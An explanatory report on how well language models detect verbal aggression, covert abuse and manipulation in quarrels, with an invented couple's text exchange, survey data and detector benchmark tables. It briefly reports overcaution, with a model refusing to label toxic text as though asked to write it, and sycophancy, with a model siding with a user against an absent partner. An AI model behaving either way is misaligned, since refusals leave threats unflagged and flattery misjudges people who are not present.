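# Do large language models detect verbal aggression and offer non-judgmental emotional support in conflict conversations?

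## What counts as aggression, need and non-judgmental support

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, generate text after training on very large collections of human writing. Many people now describe their quarrels with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues to these chatbots, and a few research systems read the messages between two people and intervene when the tone turns hostile. Computer scientists and psychologists have measured how well the models detect hostile language, infer what each person feels and needs, and write a supportive reply. Those measurements depend on how "aggression", "empathy" and "non-judgmental" are defined, because each term has several meanings in ordinary use.

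### A quarrel by text message

In an invented example, Dana and Marek live together, and Marek has promised to be at dinner with Dana's parents at seven. At 7:40 Dana texts him, "You said seven. I'm furious, and I'm embarrassed in front of my parents." Marek answers, "My boss kept me late. I had no choice." Dana writes, "You're so selfish. My sister's husband manages to turn up." Marek replies, "If you talk to me like that, you deserve to sit there on your own." Dana answers, "Get here in ten minutes or don't come home," and a minute later adds, "And send me your location."

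A model could be used in this quarrel in three ways. First, Dana could paste the messages into a chatbot and ask whether she is overreacting. The model would then be a private adviser to one party, with only the information she gives it, and she chooses which messages to paste.

A model could also check each message before it is sent. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a filter that does this for couples. It holds back messages that the model classes as aggressive and suggests a rewording, which the sender can ignore.

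The model could instead mediate, following both sides and writing to both. Chan and colleagues avoided that design because earlier research suggests couples may treat a mediator as a referee and start competing over who is right.

A filter that flags a harmless message interrupts the person who wrote it, while an adviser that misjudges the quarrel may harm Marek, who never sees the conversation.

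### How many people ask a chatbot

The available surveys cover private use of chatbots, and their results depend heavily on what the pollsters asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share falls with age, from 20% among people aged 18 to 29 to 13% among those 30 to 49, 4% among those 50 to 64 and 2% among those 65 and older. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll, asked a looser question and found a higher share, with 25% of US adult citizens saying they had at some time used AI for advice on a personal matter. Half said they would not consider it.

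The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which Elon University ran in May, is the survey that comes closest to covering quarrels. It classes 27% of US adults online as "AI companion users", but its definition is broad and includes anyone who used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Of these users, 29% had talked with AI about problems in their personal relationships, 26% had talked with it about problems in their work relationships, and 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. This means that roughly 8% of US adults online have discussed a personal relationship problem with a chatbot, and about 14% go to one for advice on difficult situations with people.

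British figures show the same spread. Deloitte surveyed 4,156 people in May 2026 and found that 26% of those who use generative AI had asked it about personal problems, but only 6% had asked about romance. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that one in three adults used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so daily, according to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025).

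The numbers are smaller if we count conversations instead of people. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about seven in every thousand conversations overall. None of these figures separates quarrels from other relationship matters, so someone who wants help writing to a crush is counted along with someone in Dana's position.

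### Anger and aggression

"I'm furious" and "You're so selfish" may come from the same state of mind, but psychologists put them in different categories. Lazzari, Jean and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of quantitative studies testing Nonviolent Communication training interventions*, define anger as a negative emotion that goes with blame, a sense of injustice and bodily changes, and aggression as behaviour intended to harm. Verbal aggression, then, means words that attack a person, such as insults, threats, contempt and hostile commands. Dana is telling Marek how she feels when she says "I'm furious", but she is threatening him when she says "don't come home". A detector that reacted to any strong emotion would flag both statements and discourage the first, which is the more useful one.

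The psychological definition depends on intent, which nobody can read directly from a text message, so engineers replace it with a list of recognisable forms. In the instructions that Chan and colleagues gave their model, verbal aggression means personal judgments, labelling, commands or accusations aimed at the partner. This definition is broad enough to cover "You said seven", which is a sort of accusation but also a plain fact. The people they interviewed about their own fights recalled obvious attacks, such as telling a partner that nobody would want to be with someone with such an awful temper, but also "whatever", which is harmless in most sentences and contemptuous in some.

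Covert abuse is manipulation or control that shows only in context or over time. The message "send me your location," for example, contains no hostile word. Dana may send it to Marek out of ordinary concern about icy roads, but it is surveillance if she demands his location every evening and punishes him when he forgets.

### Nonviolent Communication

Several research groups borrow their categories from Nonviolent Communication (NVC), a method that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed. *Toward Needs-Conscious Design* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2025) traces NVC to Carl Rogers's person-centred psychology. Rosenberg's premise is that conflict grows out of unmet needs, meaning things a person lacks in the dispute, such as respect or reassurance. People tend to voice these needs as accusations, which invite accusations in return.

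Rosenberg asks speakers to use four components instead: observation, feeling, need and request. An observation states what happened without evaluating it, as in "You said seven and it's 7:40", whereas "you're always late" is a generalisation. "I'm embarrassed" states a feeling, but "I feel that you don't care about my family" is a guess about Marek's state of mind. The need has to be general, such as consideration. "I need you here at seven" is what NVC teachers call a strategy, one particular way of meeting the need. The last component is a concrete request that the other person may refuse, such as "Next time, would you text me by half past six if you're running late?"

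The method also has a listening half, which is the model's role when somebody brings it a complaint. The listener translates an attack back into observation, feeling and need, then asks whether the guess is right. If someone tells Marek "You're so selfish", he might answer, "Are you angry because you wanted to be able to rely on me tonight?"

Rosenberg also described five kinds of speech he considered harmful. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) used them to write and label simulated quarrels between friends, relatives and partners. Dana and Marek use all five within a few minutes.

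| Kind of speech | What the speaker does | Line from the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Moralistic judgment | Labels a person as good or bad | "You're so selfish." |
| Comparison | Holds someone else up in a way that stirs guilt or resentment | "My sister's husband manages to turn up." |
| Denial of responsibility | Blames outside forces for a choice | "I had no choice." |
| Demand | Pressures the listener | "Get here in ten minutes or don't come home." |
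| Talk of what people deserve | Justifies punishment | "You deserve to sit there on your own." |

Rosenberg's categories only partly overlap with verbal aggression. A detector built on them will flag some messages that a detector of insults and threats would not, such as "I had no choice," which doesn't attack anyone.

A sentence can also follow the NVC formula and still be controlling. "When you go out on Fridays I feel anxious; I need security; would you stay in?" has all four components, but it is a means of control in a relationship where one partner decides whom the other may see. Wolfe and colleagues interviewed 14 certified NVC trainers, and all of them distinguished following the formula from caring about the other person. One said that a speaker who uses the wording to get their own way has "weaponized NVC".

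NVC is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. Lazzari and colleagues found 31 quantitative studies of NVC training and rated the certainty of the evidence on a standard scale from very low to high. In comparisons with a control group, certainty was moderate for empathy (11 studies, 1,367 participants) and communication competence (6 studies, 408 participants). It was very low for anger and aggression (6 studies, 438 participants), the outcome that matters most to anyone building a filter for hostile messages.

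Nearly all the studies relied on participants' ratings of themselves, and many took place in special settings such as prisons or nursing schools. Effects may also fade. In one randomised trial in the review, Jewish Israelis who attended a single three-and-a-half-hour session scored higher on one of two empathy measures than people who had spent the time weaving baskets, but the difference had disappeared six weeks later. NVC is easier to justify as a set of labels for messages than as a treatment for the people who send them.

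### Empathy, felt and expressed

Psychologists usually split empathy into parts. Lazzari and colleagues list three: coming to share another person's emotion, knowing what the other person feels without necessarily sharing it, and keeping that person's emotions distinct from one's own. All three happen inside a person, whereas expressed empathy is what appears in the words of a reply, whether or not the writer feels anything. "Forty minutes at the table with your parents, not knowing when he'd come, sounds mortifying" expresses empathy whether a friend types it or a program generates it. When researchers ask people to rate the empathy of a model's replies, they are measuring expressed empathy, so high ratings don't show whether the model feels anything.

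Between people, a considerate message is normally a fairly good sign of care. AI drafting makes this sign less reliable. Suppose Marek sends Dana a graceful apology that a chatbot wrote. She can't tell how much thought he put into it, and he may not be sure himself. Wolfe and colleagues call this uncertainty "Empathy Fog".

### Three meanings of "non-judgmental"

Suppose Dana tells a chatbot what she wrote to Marek and asks if she was wrong. People call three kinds of reply non-judgmental. One doesn't condemn her: "You were hurt and under pressure, and people say harsh things in that state." Another doesn't take a side in the dispute: "I've only seen your side of this, so I can't say who is in the wrong." The third approves of what she did: "He had it coming. You were right to tell him not to come home." This last reply is a favourable judgment, though Dana might well find it the kindest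 of the three.

The three can occur separately. For example, a reply may tell Dana that "don't come home" was a threat without condemning her, or scold her for her tone without saying who was right about the dinner. In this report, "non-judgmental" means only that the reply does not condemn the person speaking.

The confusion does the most harm when a model has heard only one side. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, meaning manipulating them into doubting their own perceptions. The user may feel accepted, but the model has confidently judged someone who is absent. Anthropic counts such replies as sycophancy, which is a different failure from harshness. Models can also seem harsh. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 17% of AI companion users said that they sometimes or often feel judged after interacting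 with AI.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a careful reader goes through 100 text messages and marks 20 of them as aggressive. A model flags 25 of the same 100, and 15 of its alerts are among the reader's 20. Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

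Some papers print this as 67 on a scale of 100.

Accuracy alone would make the model look better than it is. It handles 85 of the 100 messages correctly, including the 70 harmless ones it left alone, but a program that never flags anything would handle 80 correctly and catch no aggression. That program's F1 score would be zero. However, F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss, even though their importance depends on the use. Ten false alarms per hundred would soon become unbearable in a filter on everyday messages, while the five missed cases are the bigger worry for an adviser reading about threats.

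All of this treats the reader's marks as the truth. If a second reader also marks 20 messages, 12 of them the same as the first reader's, the two agree about 84 messages out of 100. But two people marking 20 messages each at random would agree about 68 on average. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so here 1 − 16/32, or about 0.50. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

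If we treat the first reader's marks as the truth and score the second reader as a detector, her precision and recall are both 12 out of 20, which gives an F1 of 0.60. The model did better than this human reader, with an F1 of 0.67. A middling F1 score can therefore come from a weak detector or from a question on which people disagree.

Real labels show a similar gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. Shen and colleagues had pairs of paid online workers rate how problematic each message in 120 simulated quarrels was, using a four-point scale. The workers agreed 78% to 80% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 to 0.44. When they rated whether a message would make the listener feel better, worse or the same, alpha was 0.42 to 0.46.

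## Detecting openly hostile language

A developer can use a general-purpose language model to detect hostile language without training it further. The developer writes an instruction explaining what counts as hostile and how the model should answer, and a program sends the instruction to the model with each message.

### How an instruction becomes a detector

The instruction begins with a definition. For Dana and Marek's messages, it might define verbal aggression as words that attack a person and then add: "Saying that one is angry or hurt does not count. Answer 1 if the last message is verbally aggressive and 0 if it is not." The sentence about anger and hurt is a boundary rule, which decides cases that the definition leaves unclear.

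In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an instruction of this kind. The instruction defines hate speech as an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, lists common forms such as threats and dehumanisation, and tells the model to answer 0 if a post is merely offensive. Dana's "You're so selfish" gets a 0 under that rule because it doesn't attack Marek as a member of a group. A good detector of hate speech can therefore fail to detect verbal aggression in a quarrel between partners.

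The developer may add labelled examples. Researchers call the method "few-shot" if the instruction contains examples and "zero-shot" if it doesn't. The developer then adds the message, either alone or after the earlier messages in the conversation.

The model answers by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.7, the developer can use 0.7 as a score and set the program to raise an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more aggression but also flags more harmless messages. A developer who can't see the probabilities can ask the model for a rating from 0 to 100 or accept its yes or no.

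A model's yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold that nobody chose, and that threshold can be far from the one human raters use. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, the usual research term for rude or abusive language. Given the same question and definitions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rated 57% as more likely toxic than not.

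Rewording the instruction may not help much. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used software to repeatedly rewrite the instruction telling Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, how to label news comments. Most of the improvement came from the model answering in the right format, not from choosing better labels. When they instead gave the model strings of numbers optimised for the task, F1 rose to 0.78 or 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the rewritten instruction. A larger model might benefit more from a better instruction, but the result suggests that a vague definition may not be the only reason a detector performs poorly.

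### Older toxicity classifiers

Before language models, developers trained toxicity classifiers on comments that people had labelled. A classifier gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1. It learns its definition of toxicity from the labels, so changing the definition requires new labels and retraining. With a prompted language model, developers can change the definition by editing a sentence in the prompt.

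The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a Google service that many studies of online conversation relied on. It will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Prompted language models will probably do much of the work it did.

Classifiers still have an advantage where people review the results, because their scores rank messages. Tonneau and colleagues ran classifiers on a representative sample of tweets and found that about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% by score. A moderator can therefore review the highest-scoring messages first. A couple's message filter has no moderator, though, and has to decide about each message as someone tries to send it.

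Classifiers also tend to process one comment at a time. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) gave whole conversations to toxic-bert, a popular classifier. It did substantially worse than with single messages, probably because it was trained on short comments.

### Scores on public posts

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a study of Reddit arguments about AI. Three researchers labelled 766 posts, 112 of them as toxic. They used Perspective's definition of a toxic comment, a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Each model received this definition and the researchers' rules for borderline cases. One rule was that criticism of an AI company is toxic only if it becomes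 rude or insulting.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

GPT-5-mini found about 110 of the 112 toxic posts but raised roughly as many false alerts. GPT-5.4-mini found about 88 and raised about 33 false alerts.

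The best model agreed with the final labels about as well as people agreed with each other. Its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as alpha does, was 0.72. The three researchers reached 0.69 before they discussed their disagreements, although that figure covers only the posts from the more heated forums. Zhang and colleagues did not test the largest models of 2026. Those may do better, but room for improvement is limited because trained annotators disagree on the answers.

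Sarcasm is a separate difficulty because the words of a sarcastic insult are often polite. If Dana texts "Great, so reliable as always", the message is hostile because the recipient has not been reliable. *RAM-SD* (2026), a paper that proposes a new sarcasm detector, describes language models as the state of the art but adds that they are sensitive to the wording of the instruction and have trouble with cultural nuance. Sarcasm between friends is often affectionate, so a model that recognises sarcasm must still work out whether the remark attacks anyone.

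### When hostile messages are rare

About 15% of the posts in the Reddit test were toxic. The share is surely much lower in most people's text messages, so an alert there would be less reliable.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are hostile, and a detector finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 45 correct alerts and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so more than half of its alerts are wrong. This happens even though both error rates look good, because there are 19 harmless messages for every hostile one.

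In general, if p is the share of messages that are hostile, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The same detector, with r at 0.90 and f at 0.05, gives very different results as p changes:

| Hostile messages per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |
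| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic, since GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 33 of 654 harmless Reddit posts. If 50 in 1,000 messages are hostile, the detector can flag no more than about 0.5% of the harmless ones for nine in ten alerts to be correct.

Judging by the last row, switching the detector on only once a quarrel has begun would partly solve the problem. However, the table's figures depend on harmless messages being equally easy to recognise everywhere. In a quarrel, harmless messages are full of anger and complaint and look more like hostile ones, so the real figure would probably be below 89%.

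Only 0.29% of the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample were hateful, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision. The trained classifiers had the same problem. Of the 0.5% of tweets they scored highest, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. An aggression detector would be right to flag some of these, so a partner's insults may be easier to distinguish from ordinary talk than hate speech is.

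### Private messages

Chan and colleagues do not report how accurate SpeakSoftly's detector is, so the best available measurement on private messages comes from a study of teenagers. Lu and colleagues used Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Annotators labelled 7,525 messages sent to these adolescents and found 40 cases of harassment, about one in 190.

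The researchers gave Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, a definition, guidelines, examples and the 50 messages before the one in question. A single pass was too sensitive to slang, joking and emotionally charged exchanges, so they added a second pass in which the model reviewed its first answer and reasons more cautiously. This cut false alerts from 156 to 109.

The finished detector caught 24 of the 40 harassing messages and raised 109 false alerts (F1 0.28). Toxic-bert caught 13 with 135 false alerts (F1 0.14), and a group of classifiers trained on public harassment data caught 16 with 82 false alerts (F1 0.23). The language model was the best of the three, but only 18% of its alerts were correct. Lu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 98%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 99.5% on these messages.

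Even the score of 0.28 may be too high, because the researchers revised their instructions over dozens of rounds and checked them against the same labelled messages they used for the final score. The labels are also not very reliable. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.11 because nearly all of that agreement was about harmless messages. A third annotator settled the disagreements. Some of the messages counted as missed are debatable, such as one the paper paraphrases as "Those people are really fucking idiotic", which insults people outside the conversation.

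Kommalapati, Gu and colleagues (2025) come closer to quarrels between partners in *Towards Preventing Intimate Partner Violence by Detecting Disagreements in SMS Communications*. They studied text messages from adolescents involved with the justice system, who face a higher risk of partner violence, and tried to detect disagreements early enough for someone to intervene. Few-shot language models struggled compared with classifiers trained on these messages, but they could beat the classifiers on messages from a different group, adolescents in the child welfare system. Information from the text of the messages improved the classifiers on the original group but did not help them generalise to the new one.

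This matters for any public product, since its developers can't collect labelled quarrels from every kind of couple. But it is only indirect evidence about hostility, because Dana and Marek could disagree about the dinner all evening without either saying anything aggressive.

### Speech

A transcript of a spoken argument loses the tone of voice, which may be the only hostile thing about a remark like "Fine, do what you want". *Verbal Abuse Detection from Short Conversations* (Irfan, Iqbal and Behl, 2025) describes a detector for smart speakers and microphones that uses both sound and words. It first estimates the speaker's emotion from acoustic features of a short recording, then uses a small neural network to process a numerical encoding of the words. Irfan and colleagues report that the system is lightweight and that its accuracy compares well with that of language models. However, they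 built the test dataset themselves, and speech recorded in a real kitchen, with a television on and two people shouting over each other, could be much harder to classify.

### Anger in buyer-seller disputes

A detector can also track how angry each side is becoming without deciding whether any single message is abusive. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues tested this in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, using 2,025 text conversations in which paid participants played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey. For each turn, GPT-4o (in June 2024) divided a total weight of 1 among anger, fear, sadness, joy, surprise, compassion and "neutral". They compared it with T5, an older model trained on tweets, which picks one emotion for each turn from that turn alone.

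GPT-4o's average anger scores correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards, compared with 0.29 for T5, an older model. T5 also produced some odd labels, such as joy for "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it", which GPT-4o labelled as anger.

The researchers then used the emotion scores to predict how participants felt about the outcome. T5's scores explained 11% of the variation, and GPT-4o's explained 25% when the instruction included examples. Adding the "compassion" and "neutral" labels raised this to 26%, and adding the earlier turns of the conversation raised it to 27%. Most of the gain came from using GPT-4o, and the earlier turns added surprisingly little.

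Buyers usually had higher anger scores than sellers at the start of a dispute. Their anger faded if the seller stayed calm, but if the seller responded angrily, both sides grew angrier and the talks tended to collapse. A program could in principle detect this escalation and step in early. However, the participants were strangers playing roles for about twenty minutes, and a high anger score does not prove aggression.

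### The word "you"

The most worrying error for anyone who wants to monitor quarrels is that Haiku 5.5 flags harmless comments more often when they contain second-person words, such as "you" and "your". Yue counted these words in comments that the crowd raters considered harmless. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments with none and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

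All seven language models that Yue tested had this bias, which also distorted how toxicity appeared to change during online arguments. Replies deep in a thread address somebody more often, so toxicity rose as a thread went on by Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly by the human labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of this false trend. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the trend stronger.

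A model can have a better overall score and still show the false trend. When Yue made Haiku and Google's Gemma 3 27B flag as many comments as the raters did, Haiku agreed with the raters more than Gemma did, but only Haiku still showed the false trend.

People in a quarrel address each other in almost every line. Even the sample request from Nonviolent Communication, "Next time, would you text me by half past six if you're running late?", contains "you" twice. A filter with this bias would interrupt people who are doing what the method recommends. The effect may not be equally large in private messages, however. Yue found it on news sites, Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages but not in conversations between people and chatbots, and did not test messages between partners.

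### Teasing and dialect

Some couples affectionately call each other "idiot". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews evidence that detectors often react to the form of such remarks and overlook how the speaker is using them. One study it cites found that a toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens were using mock insults, which in their community are friendly and help people cope with real hostility. In another study, two trained classifiers and two commercial services correctly judged only 18% to 40% of cases in which a speaker used a slur in solidarity with their own group.

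Dialect causes similar mistakes. According to the same review, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the fault lay with the human annotators, who became less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its probable dialect.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. A filter that applies one threshold to everyone will therefore flag milder messages from speakers of African American English.

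These dialect results come from trained classifiers and don't measure the gap in a prompted model such as GPT-5.4-mini. Prompted models also learned from human writing and judgments, so a developer would need to test for the bias before assuming it is absent.

### Other languages

In languages other than English, detectors can both miss hostile language and flag harmless sentences. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on sentences in eleven languages. The systems were a word list, a trained classifier and three guard models, which are language models that companies train to screen users' requests to a chatbot. Each system had to rank hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing above harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it to object to it. The measure is the chance that a random hateful statement scores higher than a random harmless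 one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In English the best system scored 0.87, while individual native speakers scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. In Arabic no system scored above 0.59. In Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it on their phones, all three guard models scored 0.54. The larger guard models were barely better than the small one in Arabic and Latin-script Hindi, but clearly better in the other nine languages. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Latin-script Hindi.

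The test is somewhat unfair to the guard models, because they weren't designed to judge hate speech. Sabadin and Harding also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds its own safety systems. But the differences between languages are large, and a couple arguing in Hindi should not expect the level of protection that English scores suggest.

### Refusals

Developers train chatbots to avoid producing abusive text, and this training can interfere with judging it. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked whether a text was toxic, the model replied, "I cannot generate text that is toxic," as if it had been asked to write the text.

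Refusals seem to be uncommon in newer models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini label more than 335,000 Reddit posts and got a usable answer for all but two. Yue set aside 198 comment threads, about 1.4% of a sample, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had responded to at least one comment in each without choosing any of the options. Yue does not say that these were refusals, but 9% of the comments in those threads were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest.

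Even rare failures to return a label can matter if they occur on the most hostile messages. If a program treats unlabeled messages as harmless, a threat that the model refused to classify goes through without a warning.

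## Aggression that depends on context or is hidden

Shen and colleagues use the example of a mother telling her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me," to show how much the meaning of a message depends on the relationship. The sentence is a tender request for company if the mother is grieving, but it is pressure if she has long tried to run her daughter's life. A detector of insults and threats would not flag it in either case, because none of the words are hostile.

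A daughter can tell whether a sentence said to her is aggressive because she remembers what happened the last time she said no, but a model that receives only the sentence has to rely on how people usually use those words.

### How a backstory changes people's judgments

Shen and colleagues wanted to measure this effect, but people rarely let researchers see their quarrels with relatives and partners. They therefore had GPT-4 write 5,772 dialogues of 10 to 15 turns between friends, relatives and partners. Some contain no conflict; for the others, they told GPT-4 to include the kinds of speech Rosenberg considered harmful, subtly where possible.

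GPT-4 also wrote two backstories for each dialogue. One makes a chosen character's behaviour easier to understand, and the other makes the same character look worse. The dialogue is the same with either backstory.

The researchers then had 91 paid online workers rate 120 of the dialogues. Each worker saw either only favourable or only unfavourable backstories. Workers who read unfavourable backstories rated the character's communication as more problematic, by 0.55 standard deviations for the whole conversation and 0.23 for individual messages. Perhaps the effect was smaller for individual messages because a plain insult reads much the same whatever came before it.

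Sympathy for the character changed most, by 0.92 standard deviations, and a statistical analysis suggests that it partly explains the difference in judgment. Raters who sympathised with a character were more lenient about the same words. Their leniency may be good judgment, but it could also lead someone to overlook a real threat from a person they like.

### What models gain from context

Shen and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in 2024 and early 2025. The models rated how problematic each message was on a four-point scale. They were given the message alone, then the message with the whole conversation, and then the message with the conversation and the backstory. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, measured against the average of two human ratings.

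| Model | Backstory | Message alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favourable | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | Unfavourable | 42 | 43 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Favourable | 43 | 48 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unfavourable | 44 | 53 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Favourable | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unfavourable | 42 | 45 | 37 |

The conversation raised scores in every row, by 1 to 9 points, and every gain except GPT-4o's 1 point was statistically significant. The backstory was much less useful. Favourable backstories did not significantly improve any model's score. Unfavourable ones raised GPT-4o's score by about 3 points but lowered Gemini's by 8 and Llama's by 15, so those two models did worse with the full history than with the message alone.

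In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama and Gemini rated messages with unfavourable backstories as more problematic than people did, by 0.25 and 0.10 points on the four-point scale. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that the models may have treated a troubled history as an excuse for harmful speech. It seems more likely that these models also rated harmless messages as problematic once they were told that a character behaves badly. This would matter for a private adviser, because the user supplies the backstory. If Dana describes Marek as selfish before pasting his messages, the model may judge all of them more harshly.

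The models also predicted whether each message would make the listener feel better, worse or the same, with F1 scores between 48 and 61. When the backstory was favourable, all three overestimated how good the listener would feel, by 0.08 to 0.12 points on a three-point scale. When it was unfavourable, GPT-4o and Llama still overestimated slightly, while Gemini underestimated. These average errors are small, but a message filter with this bias would let some hurtful messages through and overrate its own suggested rewordings.

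Guessing among four equally common ratings would score about 25, so a score in the forties is better than chance but still looks poor. The human raters agreed only modestly with each other, so no model could come close to 100. Without a score for another person rating the same messages, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the models. But disagreement between raters can't explain Llama's 15-point drop, because the human labels were the same with and without the backstory.

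The dialogues are also artificial. Raters judged them believable about 88% of the time, and the researchers dropped those that weren't before testing the models. But GPT-4 was following a list of harmful kinds of speech, which probably made the hostile lines more uniform than those in real quarrels. A short backstory written to make someone look good or bad is much simpler than the history of a ten-year marriage, so real histories may be harder for models to use.

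### Manipulation in films, videos and courtrooms

Covert abuse includes manipulation, which researchers have studied mostly in short dialogues. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition is broad enough that it could cover an apology Marek sends mainly so that Dana will stop being angry with him.

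Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* describes a collection of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. To find candidates, the researchers searched the scripts for 175 phrases common in manipulation, such as "You are too sensitive." Three students judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation and which of 11 techniques it used, such as denial, intimidation or playing the victim. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.60.

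GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative, and Llama 2 13B flagged 879. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake open aggression, such as swearing and general rudeness, for manipulation. Training Llama 2 on existing datasets of toxic comments did little to help.

GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether dialogues were manipulative or harmless 66% of the time without examples and 72% of the time with three examples. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo without examples and nearly as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo with three.

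*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on these film dialogues, on courtroom dialogues and on a new collection of dialogues from unscripted web videos. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of manipulative dialogues the model found, and the second is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated from the published precision, recall and test-set sizes.

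| Model | Films | Web videos | Courtrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% / 80% | 94% / 85% | 46% / 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% / 82% | 94% / 84% | 40% / 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% / 64% | 71% / 57% | 40% / 1% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, after training | 86% / 44% | 83% / 23% | 80% / 4% |

GPT-5 Chat labeled almost everything in the films and videos manipulative, and its accuracy there was at most four points better than always answering "yes". It missed more than half of the manipulation in the courtroom dialogues. The general-purpose models therefore seem to have no stable threshold for manipulation, so a developer would learn little from film scripts about how one behaves elsewhere.

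Gao and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a far smaller model, on labelled dialogues and a larger model's explanations. Its better results show that models can learn the distinction to some extent, at least as these annotators drew it. But the film and video tests included only dialogues on which all the annotators agreed. Annotator agreement on the full video collection was just 0.52 (kappa), so models would probably score lower on the ambiguous dialogues.

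A dialogue can also be verbally aggressive without being manipulative. Annotators marked one video dialogue as not manipulative, though it ends with "Okay, five minutes stupid cow". An accurate manipulation detector would therefore not flag this dialogue, even though it contains an insult that an aggression detector probably should flag.

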